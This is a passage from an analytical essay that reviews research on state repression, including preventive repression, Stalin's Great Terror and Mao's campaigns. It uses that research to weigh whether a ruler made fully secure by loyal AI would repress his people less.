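Rulers and dissidents try to anticipate each other, which causes a worse problem than missing data. Suppose two rulers each face 100 people who would organise protests. One ruler arrests all 100 in January and has a quiet year. The other waits, faces ten protests and arrests ten organisers after each. Both have arrested 100 people, but one country had ten protests and the other had none. A comparison would show no link between protest and repression, even though fear of protest was behind every arrest. If newspapers had missed the January arrests, the comparison would show a strong link and the first ruler would look lenient.

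Preventive repression aims to stop opposition before it forms, for example by arresting people before they can organise. In *Preventing Dissent*, Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl argue that secret police reduce protest in dictatorships in this way. Secret police agents find out who is organising, and other people stay at home because protest seems riskier. A ruler with effective secret police can therefore face few protests and still have enemies.

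The same problem affects a finding that might otherwise support the relaxation claim. Some studies find that repression peaks in countries that are neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic, a pattern scholars call "more murder in the middle". One explanation, which deMeritt sets out, is that people in a full autocracy don't protest because they expect swift and severe punishment, so the ruler uses less violence. He may feel quite secure, but withdrawing the threat would remove what keeps people from protesting.

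Some rulers also repress people well before any visible opposition would seem to justify it. *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression*, a political science blog post about autocrats short of money, notes that these autocrats often attack civilians on a scale that seems out of proportion to the threat. The attacks may make more sense as a response to the protests the ruler expected than to those that took place.

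### Using rain to study protest

To get around this problem, researchers need an outside influence that changes how much people protest but doesn't otherwise affect how much the government represses them. Statisticians call this an instrument. Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, used rainfall. People may put off a march because of a downpour, whatever the government is planning, so some of the variation in protest is unrelated to what they expect the police to do.

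Ritter and Conrad studied daily data from African provinces and US states. They used rainfall and how urban each place was to predict dissent, then tested whether repression was higher when predicted dissent was higher. Using predicted dissent kept their results from being distorted by protests that took place only because people expected the police to hold back, or by days that seemed calm because people had stayed home out of fear.

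The same two researchers corrected two errors in the article (Ritter and Monroe, 2024). They had left one type of organised dissent out of the African data and had miscalculated annual rainfall in the United States. They say their conclusions still hold. The table gives the corrected estimates of how much their measure of repression rises with each additional act of dissent.

| Places | Ordinary comparison | Using rainfall |
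|---|---|---|
| All African provinces | 0.233 | −0.088 (could be zero) |
| African non-democracies | not reported separately | 0.002 (could be zero) |
| African democracies | not reported separately | 0.271 |
| US states | 0.251 | 0.297 |

An ordinary comparison of about 6.2 million province-days in Africa supports the law of coercive responsiveness, which holds that governments respond to dissent with repression. But with rainfall as an instrument for dissent, the effect remains in democracies and disappears in non-democracies. The uncertainty interval for non-democracies runs from about −0.11 to 0.11, and even its upper end is well below the estimate for democracies.

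Ritter and Conrad attribute the difference to preventive repression. A government that hasn't tried to stop people from organising has to deal with protests when they happen. A government that has already gone after likely organisers will face fewer protests, but it isn't clear how best to respond to those that still happen. Threats may have already failed to deter these protesters, so another may not work either.

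This is evidence against using visible dissent to judge what a dictator fears, but it isn't direct evidence of preventive repression. The main comparison is between democracies and non-democracies, which differ in many other ways. The method also assumes that rain affects repression only through protest, but rain might keep the police indoors as well. In the corrected results, rainy days have slightly less dissent in African non-democracies but slightly more in African democracies and the United States. If rain simply kept people at home, it should reduce dissent everywhere, so it is unclear why rain predicts dissent.

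The result complicates the relaxation claim but doesn't refute it. A ruler whose repression doesn't follow protest from day to day might still be repressing people to stay in power, in which case real security could change his behaviour. But he would have no reason to end the repression just because protests had stopped. He would have to believe that they wouldn't resume without it, and he can't find that out while it continues.

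### Rulers who expect to stay in office

Protest is only one sign of danger to rulers, and some researchers have looked more directly at whether rulers stay in power. Abel Escribà-Folch did this in *Repression, Political Threats, and Survival under Autocracy*. Danger leads dictators to repress people, but repression may also reduce the danger, so he examined both effects together. He found that repression makes dictators more likely to stay in power.

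This supports the premise that much repression is instrumental, since rulers who repress to stay in power aren't simply mistaken that it helps. It also confirms that repression can make rulers more secure, so secure dictators could have worse records than insecure ones even if security itself made rulers gentler.

In *Repression Works (just not in moderation)* (2022), the political scientist Yuri Zhukov names Joseph Young and Emily Ritter among those who have studied how a ruler's expectations of survival affect repression. Ritter's 2014 work separates how often a ruler represses people from how severely. deMeritt reports that a stable hold on office makes repression less likely to begin, but can make it more widespread and severe once it begins.

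The number of victims depends on both how often a ruler cracks down and how severely. Suppose that over a decade, an insecure ruler cracks down in five years and jails 200 people each time, while a secure ruler cracks down once and jails 2,000. The secure ruler jails twice as many people. A possible reason for the severity is that a ruler who expects to stay for decades has more to lose if a revolt succeeds. If so, guaranteed power would remove this reason too, but a ruler who was merely very safe would still have it.

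Elected leaders are an exception to the idea that insecurity makes rulers repressive, because they can lose office at the next election yet tend to repress people least. Davenport's *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, a study of 137 countries from 1976 to 1996, found that democracy generally reduces both killing and political restrictions. Other researchers cited by deMeritt found that democracy improves human rights only when leaders are held accountable by limits on their power and competition from other parties.

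An elected leader who loses office can usually retire safely, so he has little of the fear of dying after a defeat that drives much of the killing in Egorov and Sonin's model. He also has a reason to treat people well, because voters can remove him if he doesn't. Loyal AI would make a ruler as physically safe as a retired prime minister without making him answer to anyone, so we can't infer how he would behave from the good record of democracies.

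Dictators also repress people in different ways. Communist regimes have mostly restricted speech, association and foreign travel, while military regimes have relied more on torture and killings outside the law. A scale based on violence may therefore rate a communist regime as milder than a military one even if its people are no freer. In a 2007 book, Davenport found that democracy reduces violence against people more than it reduces restrictions on civil liberties, and that serious political conflict can overwhelm both effects.

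Rulers may also attack crowds to please insiders. According to The World (2022), Davenport and colleagues studied 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006 and found that autocrats repressed protest harshly to keep the support of military leaders. In some cases the military was keener on a crackdown than the politicians. A ruler whose army consisted of loyal machines would have no generals to please, so this kind of repression should end. This finding is probably the best support for the relaxation claim in these studies, because the repression depends directly on the generals whom loyal AI would replace.

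### Repression that continued anyway

Police and officials can also keep repression going for reasons of their own. In *The States Must Be Crazy*, Davenport and Loyle used police records to study how US authorities treated the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist organisation founded in March 1968. It wanted an independent country made up of five southern states, a vote on Black Americans' national status, and reparations for slavery. It had a small military wing and threatened guerrilla war if the government tried to stop it. Most of its activities were legal, but members also carried out robberies, got into shootouts with police and hijacked a plane.

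Davenport and Loyle compared a dissident group's activities from 1968 to 1973 with the authorities' responses, using the files of fifteen local, state and federal police organisations, which recorded events by street address and hour. If repression had closely followed dissent, arrests would have risen and fallen with the group's activity. Instead, the first arrests came about two months after the group began, and some later arrests were unconnected to anything it was doing at the time.

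Repression often failed as well. Arrests and raids in the summer of 1968 didn't prevent further protests in August and September. In March 1969, after a shooting that killed one police officer and wounded another, the police made a mass arrest at the New Bethel church in Detroit. The group responded with its longest campaign, which lasted until November. Pressure in Detroit helped persuade its leaders to move their headquarters to New Orleans in 1970, closer to the land they wanted for their new country. The organisation's activity mostly ended only after raids in Mississippi in August 1971.

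The authorities kept going partly because they had a long-term plan to eliminate the group, and they took early failures as a reason to do more. The plan was instrumental, because it was meant to remove a perceived threat to the political system. Davenport and Loyle also found that particular police agents were on a "crusade" against Black radicals. The agents' hostility is harder to classify, but it gave them a reason to go on even when arrests achieved nothing.

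This is one group in one democracy, and Davenport and Loyle describe their work as a test of whether the explanations are plausible. But the case fits poorly with the claim that secure rulers repress less, because a small, lightly armed group hardly endangered the US government's survival. Loyal AI might remove the agents' prejudices and any wish to protect their jobs. But if the ruler shared those prejudices, machines would act on them more consistently than any police force.

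Davenport and Appel (2023), in *The Death and Life of State Repression*, asked what ends repression. They studied repressive spells around the world between 1976 and 2006, looking separately at how each began, escalated, ended and came back. They found that governments rarely change their repressive behaviour unless something disturbs the people in charge. Sanctions, foreign military intervention, international law and public shaming didn't reliably reduce repression. Democratisation did, and nonviolent protest helped bring it about.

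Davenport and Appel's finding seems to conflict with Davenport's earlier one, in *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, that democratisation tends to increase repression, especially political restrictions. Both could be true if governments tighten control during a transition and relax it once the transition succeeds. Davenport and Appel's finding is still evidence against the idea that a secure ruler would repress less, because repression in their data ended when people disturbed those in power, and a ruler with loyal AI would be especially hard to disturb.

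A defender of the relaxation claim could reply that none of these regimes was secure enough to make repression pointless. They may have kept repressing people because they were still in danger, and suddenly gaining guaranteed power could be a big enough shock to change a ruler's habits. The study can't rule this out, but it does suggest that a ruler won't necessarily give up repression as soon as he no longer needs it. He would have to decide to close the prisons, and after years of running them he may never do so.

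### When more violence brings less resistance

Rulers also have to consider whether repression will make their opponents fight harder. Zhukov argues that moderate repression does, because it angers people without making rebellion impossible, but that repression above a certain threshold can destroy a rebel group faster than the group can recruit.

He tested this with 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 incidents of rebel violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012. He grouped the incidents by district and month and adjusted for conditions that might affect both government and rebel violence. An average district had fewer than one rebel attack after a month without government violence, about 18 after a month with 100 government operations, and fewer than one again after a month with 250.

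A second statistical method, which allows for a sudden break, puts the threshold at 187 operations a month. It also predicts 297 rebel attacks a month just before the break, although no district in the data had more than 64. The general pattern is more believable than the exact threshold, which rests on the few months of very heavy government violence. Zhukov found a similar rise and fall in 60 to 96 percent of the conflicts he examined in 71 countries, depending on the data and method.

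The threshold depends partly on what the government knows. Suppose three out of every four bullets the rebels fire hit a government supporter, but only one in four government bullets hits a rebel supporter. The government has to fire three times as many bullets to do equal damage, and many will hit bystanders. If it could identify rebels more accurately, it could win with less violence. Zhukov found that countries with more secret police agencies had lower thresholds. With one method, a government with many agencies had to raise violence 5.7 standard deviations above its monthly average, compared with 11.5 for governments with fewer. Governments don't create secret police at random, so this suggests but doesn't prove that surveillance caused the difference.

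Loyal AI would probably help a ruler whether he stayed below the threshold or crossed it. Better information would let him stop a rebellion with fewer deaths, and machines would let him keep escalating if he failed. Many governments now avoid mass violence because they lack the means or the will, and moderate violence could make things worse. A ruler who could always reach the threshold would no longer have that reason for restraint.

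Zhukov also argues that governments can't safely dismantle the controls they used to win. If they give up surveillance, censorship or travel restrictions, a new challenger may take advantage. Deaths could therefore fall sharply while the controls remain permanently.

### Rulers outside the data

None of the rulers in these studies had guaranteed power, since even the safest depended on soldiers and officials who might turn against him. If researchers found that halving the risk of overthrow reduced repression by a tenth, we still couldn't infer what would happen at zero risk. A ruler might keep all his prisons open while he had even a slight chance of being overthrown, then close them once he had none. Or he might have stopped thinking about the danger years earlier and kept the prisons out of habit or because he liked them.

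The best way to test whether security changes how much rulers repress people would be to make some rulers permanently safer at random, by means other than repression, and compare them with the rest. Rain comes closest to such an experiment, but it changes the chance of a protest only for a day, while loyal AI would change what a ruler expects for the rest of his life. Even if rain had no effect on whom he arrested, he might reconsider his whole system of repression if he came to believe that nobody could ever remove him.

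## Stalin's terror in the Soviet archives

Joseph Stalin became much safer while he was in power, so we can compare his rule at different times instead of comparing him with other rulers. He had defeated his last serious rivals in the Soviet leadership by the end of 1929, and by 1937 nobody around him could resist him. Yet he killed far more people in 1937 than in 1930, so greater safety is not enough to make a ruler gentler. Since the Soviet archives began to open in the 1990s, historians have been able to read his orders, the quotas for arrests and executions, and the notes he wrote on police reports. They now agree on most of what he did but still disagree about why.

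### Revolt in the countryside

In November 1929 the party's Central Committee endorsed collectivisation, which forced peasants to give up their own farms and work on collective ones. According to *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2006), it was then clear that Stalin had defeated his last viable opponents. On 30 January 1930 he ordered the destruction of the kulaks, the better-off peasants, "as a class", a campaign known as dekulakization. The first targets were to shoot or imprison 60,000 of the kulaks he considered most dangerous and to deport about 150,000 other households.

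The peasants fought back. In 1930 the secret police recorded 13,754 mass demonstrations, with 2.5 million participants, and 14,000 of what they called acts of terror. Gregory and colleagues describe the situation as close to civil war. The government won by sending in special police forces and party activists from the cities.

Although the threat was real, Stalin kept the killing within limits. By May 1930 the police had shot 18,000 people and imprisoned 47,000, slightly more than he had ordered. Some regions, including the Urals, asked permission to take more victims, but Moscow refused. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, complained that local officials were treating ordinary peasants as kulaks, and the police checked tax records when people appealed. Deportations fell well short of the target because transporting and resettling families was expensive. Even so, by the end of 1932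 the campaign had uprooted at least half a million families.

Stalin's position then grew much stronger. After an assassin killed Sergei Kirov, the Leningrad party chief, in December 1934, Stalin used the murder to justify trying and executing his former rivals. The Politburo stopped holding formal meetings, and his colleagues called him "master of the house". Gregory and colleagues know of no serious threat to his life in these years and no attempt by his associates to organise a coup.

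### Order 00447

In early July 1937 Stalin told regional officials to register the former kulaks and criminals who had returned from exile, and to report within five days how many they proposed to shoot and how many to deport. Nikolai Ezhov, head of the secret police, now called the NKVD, turned the replies into a plan. Paul Gregory, in *The Great Terror*, counts fifteen meetings between Ezhov and Stalin in the four weeks before the plan was ready.

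The result was Order 00447, dated 30 July 1937, which Jansen and Petrov (2002) describe in *Stalin's Loyal Executioner*, a study of Ezhov. The order gave each region two quotas, one for people to shoot and one for people to send to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. The quotas totalled 75,950 and 193,000 nationwide. Besides kulaks and criminals, the targets included priests, members of banned parties and former White Guards, who had fought the Bolsheviks in the civil war. The police were to begin on 5 August and finish within four months.

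A three-man tribunal, or troika, passed sentence in each region. Its members were normally the local NKVD chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor. An NKVD officer from Tyumen later said that on some days he presented 50 to 60 cases an hour, and that the tribunal didn't examine the alleged crimes. In Western Siberia the NKVD chief told his officers to find places for the executions and the graves, and to cut the turf beforehand so they could put it back over the graves.

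Ezhov had invited the regions to ask for higher quotas, and they did. Western Siberia had permission to shoot 5,000 people, but by early October its tribunal had condemned almost 14,000. Omsk started with a quota of 1,000 executions, which Stalin raised to 8,000. By 10 December its total was 11,050, and the local NKVD chief asked Moscow to approve the last 50. The operation lasted more than a year.

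Alongside it, the NKVD ran what it called national operations against Poles, Germans, Latvians, Finns and other minorities with links to foreign states. These operations had no quotas. Regional officials sent lists of prisoners in albums to Moscow, where department heads often went through 600 to 2,000 cases in an evening. Ezhov and the chief prosecutor, or their deputies, then signed the lists. Officials in Moscow still couldn't keep up, so in September 1938 the Politburo handed the remaining cases to regional tribunals.

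### What the totals count

The table gives the main totals, which Jansen and Petrov took largely from NKVD and Interior Ministry documents.

| What officials counted | People sentenced | Sentenced to death |
|---|---|---|
| Order 00447, August 1937 to November 1938 | 767,397 | 386,798 |
| National operations, to November 1938 | about 335,500 | 247,157 |
| Lists of mostly senior people approved by Stalin and a few colleagues, February 1937 to September 1938 | not given | 38,679 |
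| All political cases, 1937 and 1938 | 1,344,923 | 681,692 |

The bottom row overlaps with the others and is incomplete. Jansen and Petrov estimate that the police arrested about 1.5 million people in the two years and shot 700,000 of them. Oleg Khlevniuk, a historian who has worked extensively in the archives, gives 1.6 million arrests and 700,000 executions in *Terror and Impending War*, a chapter of his biography of Stalin. Nobody knows how many other prisoners died under interrogation. There are also smaller discrepancies, such as in the national operations, where Gregory and colleagues count about 8,000 more prison sentences than Jansen and Petrov do.

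The purge of the elite is better known because Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced it in a 1956 speech. He revealed that the police had arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 party congress. But fewer than one in ten of those repressed in 1937 and 1938 were party members at the time. An explanation of the Great Terror therefore has to cover the peasants, priests and Polish workers who had no way of removing Stalin, as well as the generals.

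### A model of how many people to remove

Gregory and colleagues ask whether a ruler who cared only about staying in power might have behaved as Stalin did. In their model, some people are enemies who would join a revolt, and the rest are passive. A revolt succeeds if enemies make up more than a certain share of the population. The ruler can lower the enemies' share by removing people, which means killing, imprisoning or exiling them. Each removal also has a downside for him, so he stops as soon as he is safe. His police label everyone as an enemy or as passive, and they are right more than half the time but not always.

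Suppose that 20 people in 100 are enemies, and that a revolt succeeds if enemies exceed 10 percent. If the police never make a mistake, the ruler must remove about 11 people. (Removing 10 would leave 10 enemies among 90 people, which is still slightly too many.) If only half of those he seizes are enemies, he must remove 25, leaving 7.5 enemies among 75 people on average. If 30 percent are enemies, he must remove 50. The general formula is

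m = (α − θ) / (s − θ)

where m is the share of the population he removes, α is the share who are enemies, θ is the largest share he can survive, and s is the share of those seized who really are enemies. The next table applies it to a population of 100 with 20 enemies.

| Enemies among those seized | Removals if he can survive 10% | If he can survive 15% | If he can survive 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
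| All | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Half | 25 | 14 | 0 |
| 30% | 50 | 33 | 0 |

Gregory and colleagues write that a ruler with perfect information would remove α − θ, or 10 people. This is a small error, because each removal also shrinks the population. The figure of 50 has another problem. For 30 percent of the people on the list to be enemies, the police must label people correctly about 63 percent of the time, and they would then list only 42 people. Even if the ruler removed all 42, enemies would still make up nearly 13 percent of the survivors, so he would have to screen everyone again.

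Passive people outnumber enemies four to one, so even police who label people correctly 80 percent of the time would list as many innocent people as enemies. In the published version of the paper, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), Gregory and colleagues conclude that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill people who aren't his enemies.

In the model, better information saves only innocent people, while greater security can save enemies too. If the ruler can survive a 10 percent share of enemies, raising his police's accuracy from 30 percent to 100 percent cuts the number of innocent victims from 35 to none, but he still removes 11 enemies. If he can survive a 20 percent share, he removes nobody, however inaccurate his police are. No number of human enemies could overthrow a ruler protected by loyal AI, so the model supports the relaxation claim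 even if he has no scruples.

In Gregory and colleagues' model, a ruler with loyal AI would stop killing people but keep his dictatorship. The ruler can also hold elections, but he prefers them only if removing his enemies would be too great a burden. A more secure ruler has fewer people to remove, so their equation makes dictatorship more attractive to him. They mistakenly state the opposite in their written summary, but they do say that better information discourages a ruler from democratising, because it also leaves him with fewer people to remove.

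### How well the model fits Stalin

Gregory and colleagues accept that Stalin was more secure in 1937 than in 1930, which by itself should have reduced the killing. They argue that two other changes outweighed this. Stalin believed he had more enemies in 1937, partly because kulaks were returning from exile angrier than before, and his police were worse at identifying enemies. In 1930 the police could identify kulaks by their land and livestock. In 1937 they were looking for hidden "anti-Soviet elements", whom they found mainly through denunciations and torture.

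Much of this is plausible, but part of the argument is circular. Gregory and colleagues cite the large quotas as evidence that Stalin thought he had many enemies in 1937, but the quotas are what the model is supposed to explain. They also define security as how secure the ruler feels, then judge Stalin's security in 1937 by how completely he controlled the party and police. If he felt less safe than he was, the model could explain the killing without any increase in the number of enemies.

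They also compare convictions with arrests. About a third of those arrested in 1930 were imprisoned or executed, compared with 85 percent in 1937. The model predicts that this share will rise when enemies become more numerous or information gets worse. But in the version they use for this comparison, the police arrest people at random. If the police judge more than half of those people correctly and enemies are a minority, they can never convict more than half. The police in 1937 therefore seem to have made little effort to separate the guilty from the innocent.

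Stalin said that denunciations were worth having even if only 5 percent were true. Gregory and colleagues quote a harsher version, in which the goal is achieved even if only 5 percent of those killed are enemies. They rightly treat it as official acceptance that innocent people would die. Taken literally, though, it would have been a poor way to stay in power. If more than 5 percent of the population were enemies, killing people of whom only 5 percent were enemies would raise the share of enemies among the survivors.

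The national operations fit the model less well. Gregory and colleagues say that the police could identify these victims almost perfectly because internal passports recorded nationality. But they also report that only 390 of the 4,142 people the NKVD arrested in the German operation in the Perm region were German. Jansen and Petrov found that little more than a third of those condemned in that operation nationwide were German. Being German or Polish is also a very poor guide to whether someone would join a revolt.

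Gregory and colleagues don't claim to have proved that Stalin reasoned this way, since they have only three campaigns by one ruler. Sonin (2008) repeats that caution in *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns*. Gregory and colleagues do show that killing large numbers of innocent people isn't enough to prove a ruler mad or sadistic.

### Fear of a fifth column

Khlevniuk thinks Stalin killed so many people because he expected a war and feared that his enemies at home would join the invaders. The Bolsheviks had themselves taken power during a world war, so they knew how a war could help a government's enemies at home overthrow it. In October 1936, as four columns of General Franco's troops approached Madrid during the Spanish Civil War, one of his generals boasted of a "fifth column" of supporters inside the city. Soviet leaders soon adopted the phrase.

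Several documents support this explanation. In February 1937 Stalin sent telegrams to Spain that blamed defeats on traitors and demanded a purge of army headquarters. In the same weeks he edited a speech by his deputy Vyacheslav Molotov. Beside a passage about people who had deserted the party, he wrote that it would be worse if they deserted in wartime. That June he told military leaders that plotters in the Red Army had wanted to turn the Soviet Union into another Spain. The choice of victims also fits, since the national operations targeted minorities with ties to possible invaders, and in the autumn the government deported more than 170,000 Koreans from the border with Japanese-held territory.

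Decades later, Molotov still defended the terror, saying that because of 1937 "we had no fifth column during the war". He thought the police had been wrong about perhaps one or two victims in ten, which is hard to believe when interrogators were beating people until they confessed. Khlevniuk drew on these recollections in *The Objectives of the Great Terror, 1937–1938* (1995). They are good evidence of what Stalin's circle told one another, but Molotov had approved many of the killings himself and had a strong reason to call them necessary.

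On Khlevniuk's account, Stalin killed to counter a threat, but the threat was mostly imaginary. Control over the Soviet police and army also could not remove it, and Hitler did invade in 1941. A ruler with loyal AI at home might still fear a foreign state with its own AI, which would give him a reason to look for that state's supporters among his subjects.

### False reports and real orders

The British historian James Harris puts more emphasis on what Stalin's intelligence services told him. In *The Great Fear*, as summarised for a talk by the Cambridge research centre CRASSH (2017), Harris argues that Soviet leaders developed a hugely exaggerated fear of conspiracy and invasion, and attacked enemies who were largely of their own making. According to an article on History News Network, Soviet leaders spent much of the 1920s and 1930s expecting attacks by non-existent coalitions of capitalist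 states. Stalin also set production targets that nobody could meet, then mistook the resulting failures and complaints for counter-revolution. The historian Peter Whitewood similarly explains the purge of the army as a response to the mistaken belief that foreign agents had infiltrated its high command.

Interrogations multiplied the errors because prisoners named other people. Gregory and colleagues describe a prisoner in Novosibirsk who named five fellow conspirators and two witnesses. If each new conspirator had named five more, one arrest would have produced 780 new suspects after four rounds. A local NKVD office that ignored the names risked being accused of protecting enemies.

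Honest advisers might have corrected some of this, as Seth Herd expects an AI adviser to do. But Stalin also helped create the false reports. He wrote on one document that interrogators should beat a prisoner named Unshlikht for not naming Polish agents in each region. On another he told Ezhov that the job was to arrest people, not to "check". Better intelligence would have helped only if Stalin had been willing to believe a report that there was no conspiracy.

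### Pressure from the regions

The American historian J. Arch Getty has argued that regional party leaders pushed for mass repression. They had reason to be nervous about the December 1937 elections, because the new constitution gave the vote to priests, former kulaks and others previously barred from voting, and promised secret ballots with more than one candidate. Jansen and Petrov report that regional leaders warned of enemies preparing for the elections, and that the operation under Order 00447 was supposed to be complete by early December, just before voting on the 12th. In 1939 Stalin credited the repressions for the success of the elections.

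This may help explain when the operation began, but not why it lasted. In October 1937 the leadership removed the danger by banning contested elections, but the police went on shooting people for another year. If regional leaders did ask for the terror, they misjudged the danger to themselves, since Gregory and colleagues say that all but two of the early regional party secretaries died in it.

The regions had asked for more victims in 1930 too, and Moscow had refused. Stalin changed this in 1937, when Moscow invited them to ask for more. The records show how closely he controlled the operation. In 1937 and 1938 Ezhov visited his office nearly 290 times and spent about 850 hours there, according to Khlevniuk. Moscow approved 753,315 sentences under Order 00447, and the tribunals passed 767,397, about 2 percent more. They exceeded the limit for death sentences by a larger number, around 31,000.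 Only NKVD approval is on record for about 300,000 of the approved sentences, but Jansen and Petrov infer from other documents that Stalin probably agreed to them. In November 1938 he ended the mass operations with a single decree.

Historians still argue about this. The review article *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (2015) disputes some arguments in a collection of research on the terror.

Even if Stalin was in charge, his officials' fear increased the number of victims. NKVD officers competed to report more arrests because leniency could get them shot. Ezhov replaced the head of the Ukrainian NKVD, who had arrested 160,000 people, with someone more fanatical. Machines without this fear wouldn't have padded the lists to protect themselves, so some people might have survived. But they would also have carried out Stalin's own orders, and he wanted most of these arrests.

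### A taste for violence

The German historian Jörg Baberowski gives more weight to Stalin's character. He thinks Stalin had a taste for violence, and connects it with his upbringing in the Caucasus. If he is right, Stalin pursued some of the terror for its own sake, and greater security would not have removed that motive.

Stalin's notes provide some evidence for this, as many are simply orders to beat someone. He also arrested the wives of close colleagues, including Molotov's, and kept the husbands in their jobs. Arkady Rozengolts, the trade minister, said that Stalin used to sign papers calmly but by 1937 would fly into "a mad fit of rage". However, this statement comes from his own NKVD case file, so he could not speak freely.

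This evidence doesn't show whether Stalin acted from enjoyment, fear or calculation. Gregory and colleagues think that arresting a man's wife was the ultimate test of his loyalty, and Harrison's argument that a reputation for cruelty can be useful would also explain such arrests. Anger at supposed traitors isn't the same as pleasure in their pain. Khlevniuk found no sign that Stalin felt remorse or pity, but that could be true of a sadist or of a man who didn't care what happened to people he thought dangerous.

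The police kept the mass operations secret. They made arrests at night where possible, carried out executions in remote places and told families that the dead were serving prison sentences. A ruler who mainly wanted to frighten the public, or to be seen dominating his victims, would have let people know about the shootings. The secrecy makes more sense if Stalin wanted certain people gone without provoking everyone else, though it doesn't rule out that he also took private satisfaction in the killings.

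### Whether Stalin was secure

By 1937 Stalin was about as safe from his colleagues as a ruler who depends on human beings can be. The German invasion of 1941 tested that safety by destroying much of his army. Gregory and colleagues cite a biographer's report that he expected the Politburo to dismiss him, but it didn't. We can't tell whether he would have been as safe without the terror, since by then he had killed many of the people who might have led a revolt.

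Stalin plainly didn't feel safe. In October 1937, at a Kremlin reception for the country's best miners and metalworkers, he apologised and told his guests that some of them might be working for foreign intelligence. Officials removed the remark from the record. He also stayed in Moscow that summer instead of taking his usual long holiday in the south, which Jansen and Petrov think he did because he expected war.

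Stalin was therefore safe from insiders but didn't believe it, and his fear of a foreign war was partly justified. The relaxation claim concerns a ruler who is safe and knows it, so the Great Terror doesn't refute it, though it does refute the simpler idea that defeating all one's rivals brings peace of mind. Stalin had spent years forcing former opponents to praise him, and Khlevniuk thinks he expected them to want revenge, so each victory gave him more people to suspect.

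### After the Great Terror

Executions fell quickly once Stalin called a halt. In the Interior Ministry's figures, political death sentences dropped from 328,618 in 1938 to about 2,600 in 1939. In 1951 and 1952 there were about 1,600 a year, less than half a percent of the number in 1937. These figures leave out some large crimes, including the shooting of about 22,000 Polish prisoners in 1940 and the deaths among whole nationalities that Stalin deported during the war. But even with those included, he never again killed his own citizens at the rate of 1937.

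By 1945 Stalin had won the war, and no one in the leadership could challenge him. He abolished the death penalty in 1947 but restored it in January 1950 for crimes such as treason, spying and sabotage, in time for the Leningrad Affair. This was a purge of younger leaders who had risen through the Leningrad party, including Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran economic planning, and Alexei Kuznetsov, a Central Committee secretary. That October a court sentenced six of them to death, and they were executed within hours.

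In January 1953 the newspaper *Pravda* announced the Doctors' Plot, accusing a group of prominent doctors, most of them Jewish, of murdering Soviet leaders on behalf of foreign intelligence services. Stalin died in March. His successors freed the doctors about a month later, as they began to ease repression more widely.

The Leningrad Affair and the Doctors' Plot both targeted people close to Stalin. The Leningrad leaders were possible successors, and the doctors treated the men at the top. Stalin was in his seventies and had reason to worry about his health and his younger colleagues. Both cases fit the view that he feared a threat from the elite, and a ruler who needed neither ministers nor human doctors would have had less to worry about. But it is hard to find a real plot in either case, and Khlevniuk writes that Stalin never stopped believing that enemies surrounded him.

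If Stalin was still so suspicious, he must have had other reasons for killing fewer people. One possible reason, under the elimination model, is that he had already removed enough of his supposed enemies. The drop in killings is also evidence against a strong and constant appetite for mass killing, since he could have continued and chose not to. A taste for violence that a few victims could satisfy fits the later record better.

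Khlevniuk also notes that the terror had slowed industrial growth and made engineers afraid to suggest improvements. The army lost so many experienced officers that the government had to bring back some of those it had arrested or dismissed. Stalin never admitted that the terror was a mistake, but Khlevniuk thinks he couldn't entirely ignore the damage. If the damage held him back, it was because he needed other people's work, and loyal AI would have removed that need along with his reasons for fear.

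Stalin also kept control when he cut back the executions. The camps held about 1.7 million prisoners at the beginning of 1939, and the camps and labour colonies held about 2.5 million by the early 1950s.

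## Comparative histories of revolutionary regimes that killed after winning

Stalin attacked the kulaks partly because he wanted collective farms, which being safe in office would not have given him. A ruler who uses violence to change how people live still has this motive once nobody can overthrow him, and he might even wait until he is safe before acting on it.

In China and Cambodia, communist revolutionaries won a civil war and then killed huge numbers of people they already governed. Their leaders wanted to build a new society, but they also feared enemies. Much of the debate about both countries is over which deaths resulted from doctrine and which from fear.

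### One person in a thousand

The Chinese Communists took power in 1949. On 10 October 1950 they ordered a campaign against "counter-revolutionaries", who included former Nationalists, members of secret societies and men they called local bullies. In February 1951, party leaders set a national quota of one execution per thousand people and told officials to kill half that number first. In April, Mao Zedong wrote that three large regions would have to exceed the quota, though not by too much.

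There is no known explanation for the figure. It may come from Mao's guess in the mid-1920s that big landlords made up about a thousandth of China's rural population. Vietnam's communists chose the same ratio for their land reform in 1953, also without explaining it. In the model by Gregory and colleagues, a ruler removes as many people as he must to make himself safe, but it seems unlikely that two countries needed exactly the same proportion.

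The new government did face danger. The Nationalists still held Taiwan, and Mao launched the campaign two days after his party decided to enter the Korean War. But he told his security minister, Luo Ruiqing, that the war was a unique opportunity, because it would silence people who objected to mass executions. The historian Yang Kuisong thinks Mao wanted to eliminate everyone who might favour a Nationalist return. That is preventive repression, and a ruler with loyal AI would have less need of it. But Mao's idea of who was dangerous came largely from his theory of class.

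Many officials exceeded their execution quotas. In eastern Sichuan, they executed 6,000 people in six days in April 1951, just before they lost the authority to approve death sentences. The historian Zhou Xun found in the archives that killings in Guizhou and Sichuan far exceeded the quota, and the reported national total of 712,000 is probably too low. Some local administrators used the campaign to get rid of possible political rivals, according to *China*, a Tufts University case study of the period.

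Mao then slowed the killing for practical reasons. He warned that too many executions would lose the party public sympathy and workers. In May 1951 he introduced a new sentence, death with a two-year reprieve and forced labour, partly to keep the prisoners as workers. He added that the party could still kill them at any time.

### What Mao knew about the famine

Far more people died of hunger under Mao than by execution. In 1958 he began the Great Leap Forward, which merged farms into huge communes and put millions of peasants to work on projects such as backyard steel furnaces. Officials reported impossibly large harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. Estimates of rural deaths in the famine that followed range from 16.5 million to 45 million. If the leaders didn't know what was happening, the famine strongly supports Seth Herd's claim that bad management kills more people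 than malice.

The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that during the famine, death rates were higher in the parts of the countryside that grew more grain per person. They calculated that rural China as a whole kept enough food that sharing it evenly would have prevented a severe famine. But the government set its demands in advance, based on expected harvests, and took a larger share from productive areas. It couldn't adjust when the harvest failed.

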